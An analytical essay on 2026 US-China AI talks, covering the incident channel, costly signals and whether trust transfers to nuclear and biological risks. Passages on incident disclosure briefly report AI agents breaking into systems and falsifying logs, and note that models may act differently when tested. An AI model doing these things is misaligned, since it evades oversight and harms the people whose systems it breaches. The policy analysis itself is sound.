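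The formal talks began within trade negotiations held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites the Chinese Commerce Ministry as saying that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, also set up the AI dialogue and held its first session. Diplomats and national security officials had run the Geneva meeting. The new arrangement puts two senior officials who already meet often in charge of the AI talks, but it mixes AI safety with tariffs and chips. If China offers a concession on AI, American officials will find it hard to tell whether China wants safer AI or looser export controls. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping any talks about export controls separate.

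Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced the results in nearly identical words, printed together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announcements establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". According to the White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the leaders agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing's foreign ministry responded that it respected the American wording but kept using its own.

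Both texts leave out most of what the channel would need to work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what notice each side would give the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments still had not said by mid-November who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

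Neither text limits AI development, and Trump had not wanted limits. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

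The Chinese account is vaguer and does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua, as relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. He had said almost the same thing at the White House in September, so the Chinese account gives no sign of a new commitment. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the American government's international broadcaster, VOA, adds that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

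Xi may have promised more in private than his officials published, or Bessent may have reported a general remark as a specific promise. In either case, Beijing could later depart from the understanding without contradicting anything it has said publicly.

Bessent also described the commitment in two ways. In the first, humans take part in any military decision that an AI system makes. In the second, neither side launches a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order would violate the first rule but probably not the second. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Frudd notes that seven weeks earlier, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for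 an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Such a command could keep humans in charge of major operations, but Chinese planners have no way to confirm that it will.

The exchange due in November was a separate event. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, dates the next session to 27 November, eight days after the presidents met, and says the two sides were again using the trade talks to prepare for it. It is unclear whether that session took place.

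### Have Trump and Xi bonded?

Xi went to the airport on 18 November to welcome Trump. He had not done this for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two men hugged at the foot of the aircraft stairs. The next day Trump called Xi his friend and told him they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Their talks continued into an unplanned lunch that kept the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, waiting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

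The summit between Trump and Xi clearly met two of Holmes and Wheeler's four conditions for a bond, as nearly every summit does. The two leaders were in the same room, and they knew who was taking part in their conversation.

The third condition is a shared focus on the fear that drives both sides. Bessent came close to this when he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But after returning from Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd, and Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and called them dangerous. Neither man has publicly asked whether China might build such models partly because it fears American ones, as an American leader with security dilemma sensibility would.

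The public evidence for the fourth condition, a shared mood, is weaker than it looks. The two presidential couples' private tea at the White House in September, and the tour of the National Archives that followed, may have helped the two men see each other as people. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) describes both events, but as the Chinese government wanted people to see them. Neither president has said or done anything that shows he counts the other country's security as part of his own country's.

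Public warmth is weak evidence of a bond because both men had other reasons to show it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told Bloomberg in a report carried by The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option", because officials in Beijing think others in Trump's administration are driving the new chip restrictions. Xi would then have good reason to hug Trump even if he felt nothing for him. The airport welcome also returned a courtesy, since Trump had received Xi the same way in Washington. Trump praised the ceremony as a mark of "great respect", so Xi could expect the gesture to please him.

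Suppose an observer in Washington begins with t at 1/3. He thinks that every benign Chinese leader would have given Trump this welcome, and that nine in ten hostile ones would have too. By Bayes' rule, the welcome should raise t only to 0.36.

The earlier meetings are another reason for caution. Trump had already called Xi "my friend" in a banquet toast in May, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump and President Xi Exchanges Toasts at a State Banquet* (2026). *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research centre CSIS, concluded that Xi's talk of stability seemed aimed at prolonging the trade truce and heading off new export controls. Six months later, the two leaders were showing their friendship more openly, but export controls had tightened.

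A relational theorist can still find some support in Beijing's reported interpretation of those controls. Gorbachev came home from Reykjavik blaming hawks in Washington and thinking better of Reagan. If Xi also blames Trump's officials and excuses Trump, he is interpreting bad news as a leader who had bonded with Trump would. But Garcia Herrero's explanation does not require a bond. Xi may have correctly worked out who wrote the rules and decided that the president is best able to stop them.

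Trump's remark about being in charge tied good relations to two individuals, which suggests that the trust, if it exists, will not carry over to the next president. In the formula for a change of leader, his remark implied that s, the probability that the benign type belongs to the state, is close to zero. He has about two years left in office. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump had kept his approach to China even after his party's losses in the November midterm elections. Xi would still need evidence that the country would keep that approach under another president.

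### Would a hostile government have refused any of this?

Few of the steps so far would have troubled a government that wanted to exploit its rival's restraint on AI.

| Step | Would a hostile government refuse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the dialogue | No | Talking is cheap, and each side may learn something about the other's systems |
| Agreeing to an incident channel | No | A hostile government also wants to avoid a war that a malfunction starts |
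| Calling for human control of AI | No | Nobody outside can check, and the promise has no clear terms |
| American licences for Nvidia's H200 chip | Perhaps | The chip helps Chinese developers, but sales also earn money and may slow China's own chip industry |
| China's suspension of its ban on exporting certain minerals to the United States | Perhaps | China gives up leverage, but gains time under the trade truce |

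The last two steps do involve some sacrifice. But Bessent described the H200 as a second-tier chip and said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was building its own supply. China's suspension, which covers gallium, germanium and antimony, was due to expire in late November. Extending it during an argument about chips would be more informative than granting it was in calmer times.

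George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to build more mutual trust. Kydd also advises mistrustful rivals to start small, but not so small that a hostile state would take the same step just to appear trustworthy. Soybean purchases may well improve relations, but Washington can learn very little from them about how China would behave if it were ahead in AI.

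Some people on each side also regard talk of AI safety as a trick. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China the advantage. When Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower development, Chinese state-backed media accused him of spreading fear to give the United States the advantage. An official who thinks this way assumes that q, the share of hostile governments that would make the same gesture, is close to 1, so he will learn almost nothing from a proposal for restraint, even a sincere one.

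The incident channel could become more informative once someone uses it. A government that reports a serious accident admits that its companies lost control of a system, and gives its rival an idea of what that system can do. A government that cared only about its lead would prefer to keep quiet. But a state could also break into a rival's network deliberately and then use the channel to blame a runaway agent. The receiving side would therefore need some independent way to check the first alert to gain anything from it.

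### The chip rules of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips. The rules cover remote access, including overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. They came during a scandal at Nvidia over alleged Chinese spying, an allegation Beijing called groundless. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter.

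Chinese officials who followed Kydd's rule of treating every defector as hostile would conclude from the chip restrictions that the Americans want to keep China weak. But a government that was afraid of China would also restrict chips. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against Chinese models, and American officials who believe this would want the restrictions even if they had no wish to exploit China.

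How much the rules should damage trust therefore depends on how likely Beijing thinks a benign but nervous United States would have been to issue them. Suppose Beijing starts with t at 1/3 and is sure that a hostile America would have issued the rules. If it thinks the chance that a benign America would have done so is 70 per cent, t falls only to 0.26, but if it puts that chance at 20 per cent, t falls to 0.09. American officials could limit the damage by explaining which military use they fear and what would lead them to relax the rules, although a hostile government could offer the same explanation.

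China's threat is weaker evidence of whether it is benign or hostile, since both types of state answer defection with defection. Beijing is threatening countermeasures to show that it will fight over chips, which Yoder would class as a signal of resolve. It might reveal more about its intentions to Washington by holding back a countermeasure it could use. Garcia Herrero advises China not to reimpose its controls on rare earths because that would wreck the truce. That reason is self-interested, so Washington could not read this restraint as clear proof of goodwill either.

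The two governments show little trust by the hedging test, because both are adding precautions. The United States is closing gaps in its export controls, and China is building its own chips so that it doesn't need to buy American ones.

### What would a costly signal about AI look like?

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They use four mechanisms, which differ in when the signal becomes costly to the sender.

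| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | Promising publicly to test models before release |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Building large facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | Bit by bit, as long as the commitment lasts | Accounting continuously for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

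The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would be a weak case of tying hands, because neither president has published a promise that anyone could accuse him of breaking.

The scheme is a useful list of options, but some of the costs on it don't help distinguish a hostile government from a benign one. A testing laboratory costs both the same, and a hostile government may want one to improve its own weapons. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also count companies as senders of signals. They cite Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product, giving up early revenue. Chinese officials might learn something about Anthropic from this, but much less about the American government, which did not make the decision.

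Admitting outside evaluators is one of the more promising ways for a government to show that it is not hostile. If American and Chinese experts could test each other's most capable models, a government preparing to use one for cyberattacks would risk exposure. But evaluators can examine only the model they are shown. Soviet and American inspectors could watch missiles being destroyed under the INF Treaty, whereas a developer could copy a model and keep a more dangerous version in a different data centre. A capable model might also behave differently if it recognised a test. Because evaluators could steal secrets, even a benign government might refuse them, so a refusal would not show that a government was hostile.

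Governments could also promise to disclose serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Like other domestic reforms, a reporting law does not depend on the rival's good faith. Disclosure would be hard to verify, however, because a government that reports nothing may have had no incidents, may be hiding them or may not know about them. VOA recounts that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. A company in that position could fail to report an incident because falsified logs had hidden it.

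The receiving state can check for itself any incidents that reach its own networks. Even a low detection rate could discourage concealment. If a state hides five such incidents and its rival has an independent one-in-five chance of discovering each, the rival has about a two-in-three chance of discovering at least one. This would not work for accidents that stay inside a laboratory.

Limits on deployment would be a greater sacrifice, because a state would give up revenue or military advantage. They are also the hardest to verify. An observer watching a drone strike cannot tell whether a person chose the target or merely approved a machine's choice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He fears that without clear limits, commanders will come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure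 of war. A human would then be involved in every decision, as Bessent's formula requires, but would have little control. A government could also reverse a limit on software in minutes, whereas Gorbachev's successors would have needed years to rebuild the missiles he gave up.

Chips are easier to inspect than models because they are physical objects that need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes several partly independent checks on large data centres, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. If one check failed, another might still reveal a violation. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this technology. A state could show good faith now by paying for that work and letting the other side try to defeat the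 resulting checks. A hostile government would have less reason to do this, because the technology might later expose its own cheating.

Brookings argues that the two governments should discuss red lines and limits on releasing models only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. The order is sensible, but early steps that any government would take will not restore the trust those discussions require.

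### What do analysts expect from the channel?

Most analysts who have commented expect the channel to be useful in a narrow way. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

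None of these uses requires much trust. Both governments would want to know if a hospital network had failed by accident, just as two hostile navies might both want to avoid a collision. Bessent has suggested other topics of shared interest, including autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Xiao argues in the title of her article for building AI safety "despite mutual distrust".

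Expectations for the dialogue itself are lower. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson did not expect a major breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

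Other sceptics doubt that the governments can make the channel work. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points out that the two governments have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* raises the aggregation problem in practical terms, arguing that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. This objection seems stronger than the general complaint that the two countries distrust each other, because distrustful governments could still use an alert, but only if they had people competent to interpret it.

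Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but told Bloomberg it would not change Washington's choice to compete with China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more pressure for export controls when the new Congress meets in January, because Democrats have signalled that they will push for strict ones.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such forums last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime talks continued in 2026, when officers met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military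 maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China had cancelled the talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in April 2024. Triolo thinks that an AI channel could remain useful when tension rises, if the two sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange. Both sides would also have to resist suspending it as a protest.

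## Would trust gained in AI talks carry over to nuclear, biological and other risks?

A patient may trust a surgeon to remove her appendix but not to manage her savings, and a successful operation gives her no reason to trust him with the savings. Many philosophers therefore treat trust as a relation with three parts, in which one party trusts another with some particular thing. Annette Baier analysed trust this way in 1986, and Russell Hardin gave a similar analysis in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, Hardin explains that I trust you because I think you have an interest in taking my interests "in the relevant matter" seriously.

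If Hardin is right, a state that trusts a rival on one matter needs a further reason to trust it on another. If China promptly told Washington about a runaway AI system, Washington would learn something about how China handles such systems, but it would need a further premise to conclude anything about Chinese missiles.

Hardin's definition of trust offers one possible reason to expect it to carry over. He says that you take my interests into account because you value continuing our relationship. A state that behaves well on AI for the sake of good relations has the same motive on any issue where bad behaviour would spoil them. But if good relations are worth 5 to that state, it will pass up a gain of 2 from cheating on AI and accept a gain of 10 from cheating on nuclear arms. Trust of this kind should therefore carry over only to issues where the state would gain less from cheating than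 good relations are worth to it. Kydd would not call this trust, because the state's motive is fear of later losses.

### How much does a signal about AI reveal?

Kydd's model of reassurance, as Yoder and Haynes describe it, assumes that a player who is benign in one round is also benign in the other, so trust gained in the first carries over to the second. This is reasonable when the first round concerns one sector of a front and the second concerns the whole front. It is less reasonable for AI and nuclear weapons, because a state might want to reciprocate cooperation on one and exploit it on the other.

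The rival therefore needs two types, one for each issue, and the result depends on how closely they go together. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose Washington puts the chance that China is benign on AI at 0.3, and the chance that it is benign on nuclear arms at 0.3 as well. Suppose Washington also thinks that if China is benign on AI, it has a 0.6 chance of being benign on nuclear arms. If China is hostile on AI, that chance must be about 0.17, because the two cases have to average out at 0.3:

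0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.17 ≈ 0.3.

China then does something costly on AI, and Washington's trust on AI rises to 0.7. Its trust on nuclear arms becomes

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.17 ≈ 0.47.

This is much higher than 0.3, but still below the 1/2 that a benign state needs to cooperate in the border example.

More generally, let a be the chance that a rival is benign on the second issue if it is benign on AI, and b the chance if it is hostile on AI. When trust on AI changes, trust on the second issue changes by (a − b) times as much. Here a − b is 0.43, so about 43% of the gain carries over. The table shows how the result depends on the link between the two issues. Trust on nuclear arms starts at 0.3 in every row.

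| Link between the issues | a | b | Nuclear trust if AI trust rises to 0.7 | If AI trust rises to 1 | If AI trust falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Opposed | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

If trust on AI and trust on nuclear arms are moderately linked, trust on AI has to reach about 0.77 before nuclear trust reaches 1/2, and nuclear trust can never exceed 0.6, however well China behaves on AI. A state that would lose 3 instead of 1 by cooperating alone needs trust of 3/4, so no signal about AI could be enough. Nuclear arms are probably an issue where cooperating alone would bring the larger loss.

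Trust below the threshold can still be useful because it changes which first steps are possible on the new issue. Kydd's range of workable first steps runs from 0.6 to 1.5 at t = 0.3, and from 0.94 to about 16 at t = 0.47. At the higher level of trust, a benign state could risk almost any opening concession on nuclear arms. But the smallest convincing concession is more than 50% larger, because a hostile rival has more to gain by fooling a state that half trusts it. Success on AI could therefore make a large nuclear concession easier to offer and a small one less informative.

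Restraint in one area could also suggest less restraint in another. A government might accept limits on military AI because it is relying on a larger nuclear arsenal instead. Its restraint on AI would then be a mildly bad sign about its nuclear plans.

Officials can't look up a and b, but they can ask why the rival behaved well on AI and whether the same reason would apply to the other issue. A government that reports AI accidents because it fears accidents has a motive that extends to other dangerous technologies, unlike one that reports them to get looser export controls.

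### Do bonds and dispositions reach further?

On the relational account, trust gained in AI talks should carry over to other issues, and it hardly matters how correlated those issues are. The leader has come to care about the other side and not just about one bargain with it. If Trump came to count China's security as part of America's, that should affect every decision he makes that could harm China, whether it concerns chips or missile defences.

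Even so, a bond of a given strength will not prevent betrayal equally well on every issue. In the border example, the leader of a hostile state became benign once he valued his rival's payoff more than a third as much as his own. If exploiting his rival gained him 4 instead of 2, he would have to value his rival's payoff more than his own. If exploitation still gained him 2 but his rival lost 4 instead of 1, valuing his rival's payoff a sixth as much as his own would be enough. Bonds should therefore restrain leaders best where a betrayal would hurt the other side badly and gain the betrayer little, which describes a nuclear attack much better than the theft of a chip design.

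The bond also helps only with what the leader controls, and it ends when he leaves office. An American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't know what most biologists in his country are doing. The benefit depends, too, on who forms the bond. Bessent and He Lifeng run the SI Dialogue as an extension of their trade talks, so any bond between them should help with tariffs sooner than with nuclear weapons.

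Generalized trust should carry over to the widest range of risks, because it is not specific to AI or China. But Rathbun treats it as a personal trait, so a few rounds of talks are unlikely to make officials more trusting, though the talks may benefit from officials who already are.

### Nuclear, biological and cyber risks compared

How trust can carry over depends on the issue. A personal bond can carry over only if the same people decide both issues, and a signal only if the same motives operate in both. If each side can detect cheating by the other, direct evidence will soon replace trust gained elsewhere, whether that trust was right or wrong. Otherwise, a government may keep relying on a mistaken inference for years.

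| Risk | Do the same people decide as on AI? | Do the same motives operate? | Can each side see cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | The presidents, but not the AI negotiators | Yes, since neither side wants an accident | In part |
| Nuclear arms limits | The presidents, but not the AI negotiators | In part, since each fears the other's advantage | Silos well, warheads and small tests poorly |
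| Biological risks | Hardly | In part for accidents, hardly for weapons | Very poorly |
| Cyber intrusions | The presidents, but intelligence services run operations | For runaway agents, but not for spying | Intrusions often, those responsible less often |

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the difference between the two nuclear rows in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He said arms control concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, while nuclear risk reduction covers the practices that help states avoid mistakes and miscalculation. The SI Dialogue is mainly about mistakes. A government that uses an AI incident channel honestly because it fears a runaway system probably also fears an accidental nuclear war. Its conduct is therefore some evidence of how it would use a nuclear hotline, but much weaker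 evidence of how many missiles it wants.

The United States leads in both AI and nuclear weapons, and China is trying to catch up, so each country has similar motives for resisting limits in both fields. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and notes that China has less reason to accept limits. The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 by 2030, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 American weapons, which he said would be hard to do. He is also reluctant to give up a lead in AI.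 "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If China refuses limits in both fields, Washington cannot tell whether it does so because it is ambitious or only because it is behind.

The United States and China have also disagreed over what nuclear monitoring shows, although an underground explosion is easier to detect than most kinds of cheating. In February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and muffling the explosion to hide it, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban, replied that its system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, then said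 in a speech that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that was probably an explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China called the accusation unfounded and a pretext for American testing.

Yeaw also said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to its test site as the United States allows near its own in Nevada. If so, China could reassure Washington on this point by allowing closer stations, whatever happened in the AI talks. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pushing for a broader step of this kind. Each side would learn more about the other's nuclear intentions from visiting a nuclear site than from the other's good conduct on AI.

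Biological risks are the least promising on all three counts. Universities, companies, health ministries and military laboratories all handle dangerous pathogens, and no president supervises them closely. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a plan for inspections in 2001. Equipment that makes vaccines can often make weapons, so even an inspector might not be able to tell what it was being used for. A government that trusted a rival on biology because of the rival's record on AI would be unlikely to find out if it was wrong.

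AI talks could help with biology directly in one narrow area. Both governments have reason to stop terrorists from using an AI model to design a pathogen, and they could exchange ways of testing models for that ability. This would reduce a biological danger without either side having to trust the other's laboratories, so success would reveal little about what happens in them.

Cyber intrusions overlap with AI more than any other risk here, because the incident channel is meant for cases where an AI agent breaks into foreign computers. VOA reports that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent has already breached a government health data portal. If China said that a similar intrusion was an accident and American investigators could confirm it, Washington would have good reason to take the next such message more seriously. But both countries spy on each other and intend to continue. A government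 might be honest about runaway agents and still order intrusions of its own. It might also keep quiet about an accident because an investigation would expose its spies, so silence in the AI channel would not prove bad faith about AI.

### How could mistrust travel?

Mistrust can spread between issues in the same way as trust. In the example with a moderate link, good news about AI raised Washington's trust on nuclear arms from 0.3 to 0.47. If Washington then learned that China had faked the good news and was certainly hostile on AI, its trust on nuclear arms would fall to 0.17, below the 0.3 it would have been without the talks.

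The quarrel about Covid-19 shows how suspicion can spread from one risk to another when the same motive applies to both. The official website that carried the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) also featured a page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19". China rejects the claim that the virus came from one of its laboratories. An American official who believes that China hid a catastrophic laboratory accident will naturally ask whether it would report an AI accident. Even if he is wrong about the virus, his inference is sensible if the same fear of blame would lead a government to hide both. The alleged nuclear test could have the same effect, because an official who thinks China muffled an explosion may also expect it to falsify an AI incident report.

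Mistrust can also carry over from one issue to another because of the people involved. A leader who feels humiliated at a summit may see hostility in everything his counterpart does afterwards. His grudge could affect every issue he controls, just as a bond with his counterpart might. A government full of people who expect the worst of others will expect it on every issue.

A dispute in one area can halt talks in another without any loss of trust. China broke off talks on nuclear arms control after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association. China may have concluded from the transfers that the United States was hostile in general. Or its opinion may not have changed, and it may have withheld talks that Washington wanted as a punishment. If China was bargaining, it could resume the talks the next day, whereas lost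 trust would take longer to restore. Xi seems to take the danger of mistrust seriously. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, he warned that it could turn minor friction into major conflict, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

### What followed the Biden-Xi statement of 2024?

The closest thing to a test began in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that the Chinese summary echoed this. Because the statement concerned AI and nuclear weapons together, any trust it created would be weak evidence that trust carries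 over from one to the other.

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the two countries were "building a foundation" for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety. But he said he was not predicting further steps, saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and had received no assurances from Trump's incoming team. China had moved a little, since it had declined two months earlier to endorse a similar principle at an international meeting in Seoul. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had this agreement a year before.

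Formal nuclear talks between China and the United States did not resume. In February 2026 the Chinese ambassador Shen Jian repeated that China would not join new negotiations with the United States and Russia at that stage. The Arms Control Association's account of the Shenzhen summit still gives November 2023 as the date of the last US-China meeting on nuclear arms control. Chinese and American officials met quietly on the sidelines of other gatherings in 2026, but they did so to discuss the accusation about nuclear tests.

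The principle of human control lasted better than the process it was supposed to start, as events after Biden left office show:

- **American law kept it.** Congress had written into the defence act for 2025 that AI must not compromise the principle of keeping a human in the loop on nuclear weapons. National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control* reports that the two members who wrote this provision, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked Trump in September 2026 to get Xi to commit to the same principle. Xi had given Biden much the same commitment less than two years earlier.
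- **American diplomacy was less consistent.** In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United Nations lists the United States among the nine opponents, along with Britain, France and Russia, but not China. A government may support a principle and dislike a resolution that contains it, so the vote does not show that Washington had changed its policy.
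- **Trump and Xi returned to the idea in Shenzhen.** Their unwritten understanding of November 2026 covered military decisions in general, according to Bessent.

Trump's team seems to have reached a similar position independently, and Bessent presented it as an achievement of Trump's trip. Trust isn't needed to explain this, because even a hostile leader wants to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war. By Kydd's reasoning, the 2024 statement should have changed few minds, and that appears to be what happened. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether trust carries over to other risks, since it may not have created any new trust.

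The relationship between Biden and Xi is slightly more informative. They had known each other for over ten years. According to Sullivan, they set their notes aside near the end of the meeting in Lima to reflect on this, and Biden said that their bluntness had made the relationship work. If they had a bond, it did not keep the nuclear talks going in 2024, even though both men were in office with authority over the matter and their officials held talks on AI in Geneva during the same period. BusinessLIVE says the Geneva talks probably did not cover nuclear launch decisions. A relational theorist can reply that Biden and Xi respected each other but had no bond, and Sullivan's description of his own president's diplomacy is hardly enough to settle the question.

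### Missiles and anthrax

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows that a state's compliance with one arms agreement can be a very poor guide to its compliance with another. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed its first agreement with the United States to limit strategic nuclear arms and the Biological Weapons Convention. It largely kept to the missile limits, but over the next few years it built a huge secret network of laboratories and factories for germ weapons, partly under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

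In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Two months later, Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II. When the US government asked about the deaths in 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and kept to that story until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Gorbachev's concessions on missiles and troops did not end the Soviet biological weapons programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a biological institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain, and his first-hand account of the programme changed Western beliefs about it. By then American inspectors had been watching the Soviet Union destroy missiles for more than a year. Their reports were accurate, but an official who inferred from them that Moscow was also keeping its promises on biological weapons would have been wrong.

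Distrust over Soviet biological weapons did not do much damage to nuclear arms control either. The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow in May 1990, and Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev, but they kept their complaints private, partly to protect Gorbachev and the arms talks. In July 1991 Bush and Gorbachev signed START, a treaty that cut strategic nuclear arms and provided for detailed inspections. Washington could therefore check Soviet missiles for itself instead of guessing about them from Soviet behaviour on biological weapons.

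The Soviet missile and biological weapons programmes differed on all three counts in the table above. Gorbachev was formally in charge of both, but a small group of military and industrial officials ran the secret biological programme, and historians disagree about how much he knew and when. He wanted to cut the cost and danger of the nuclear arms race, while officials in the biological programme apparently believed that the United States still had one of its own. Nixon had renounced germ weapons in 1969 and then shut the American programme down, but without inspectors, the Soviet officials could treat his announcement as a trick. A germ weapons factory is also harder to identify than missiles, which are large and few, because it can look like a vaccine plant.

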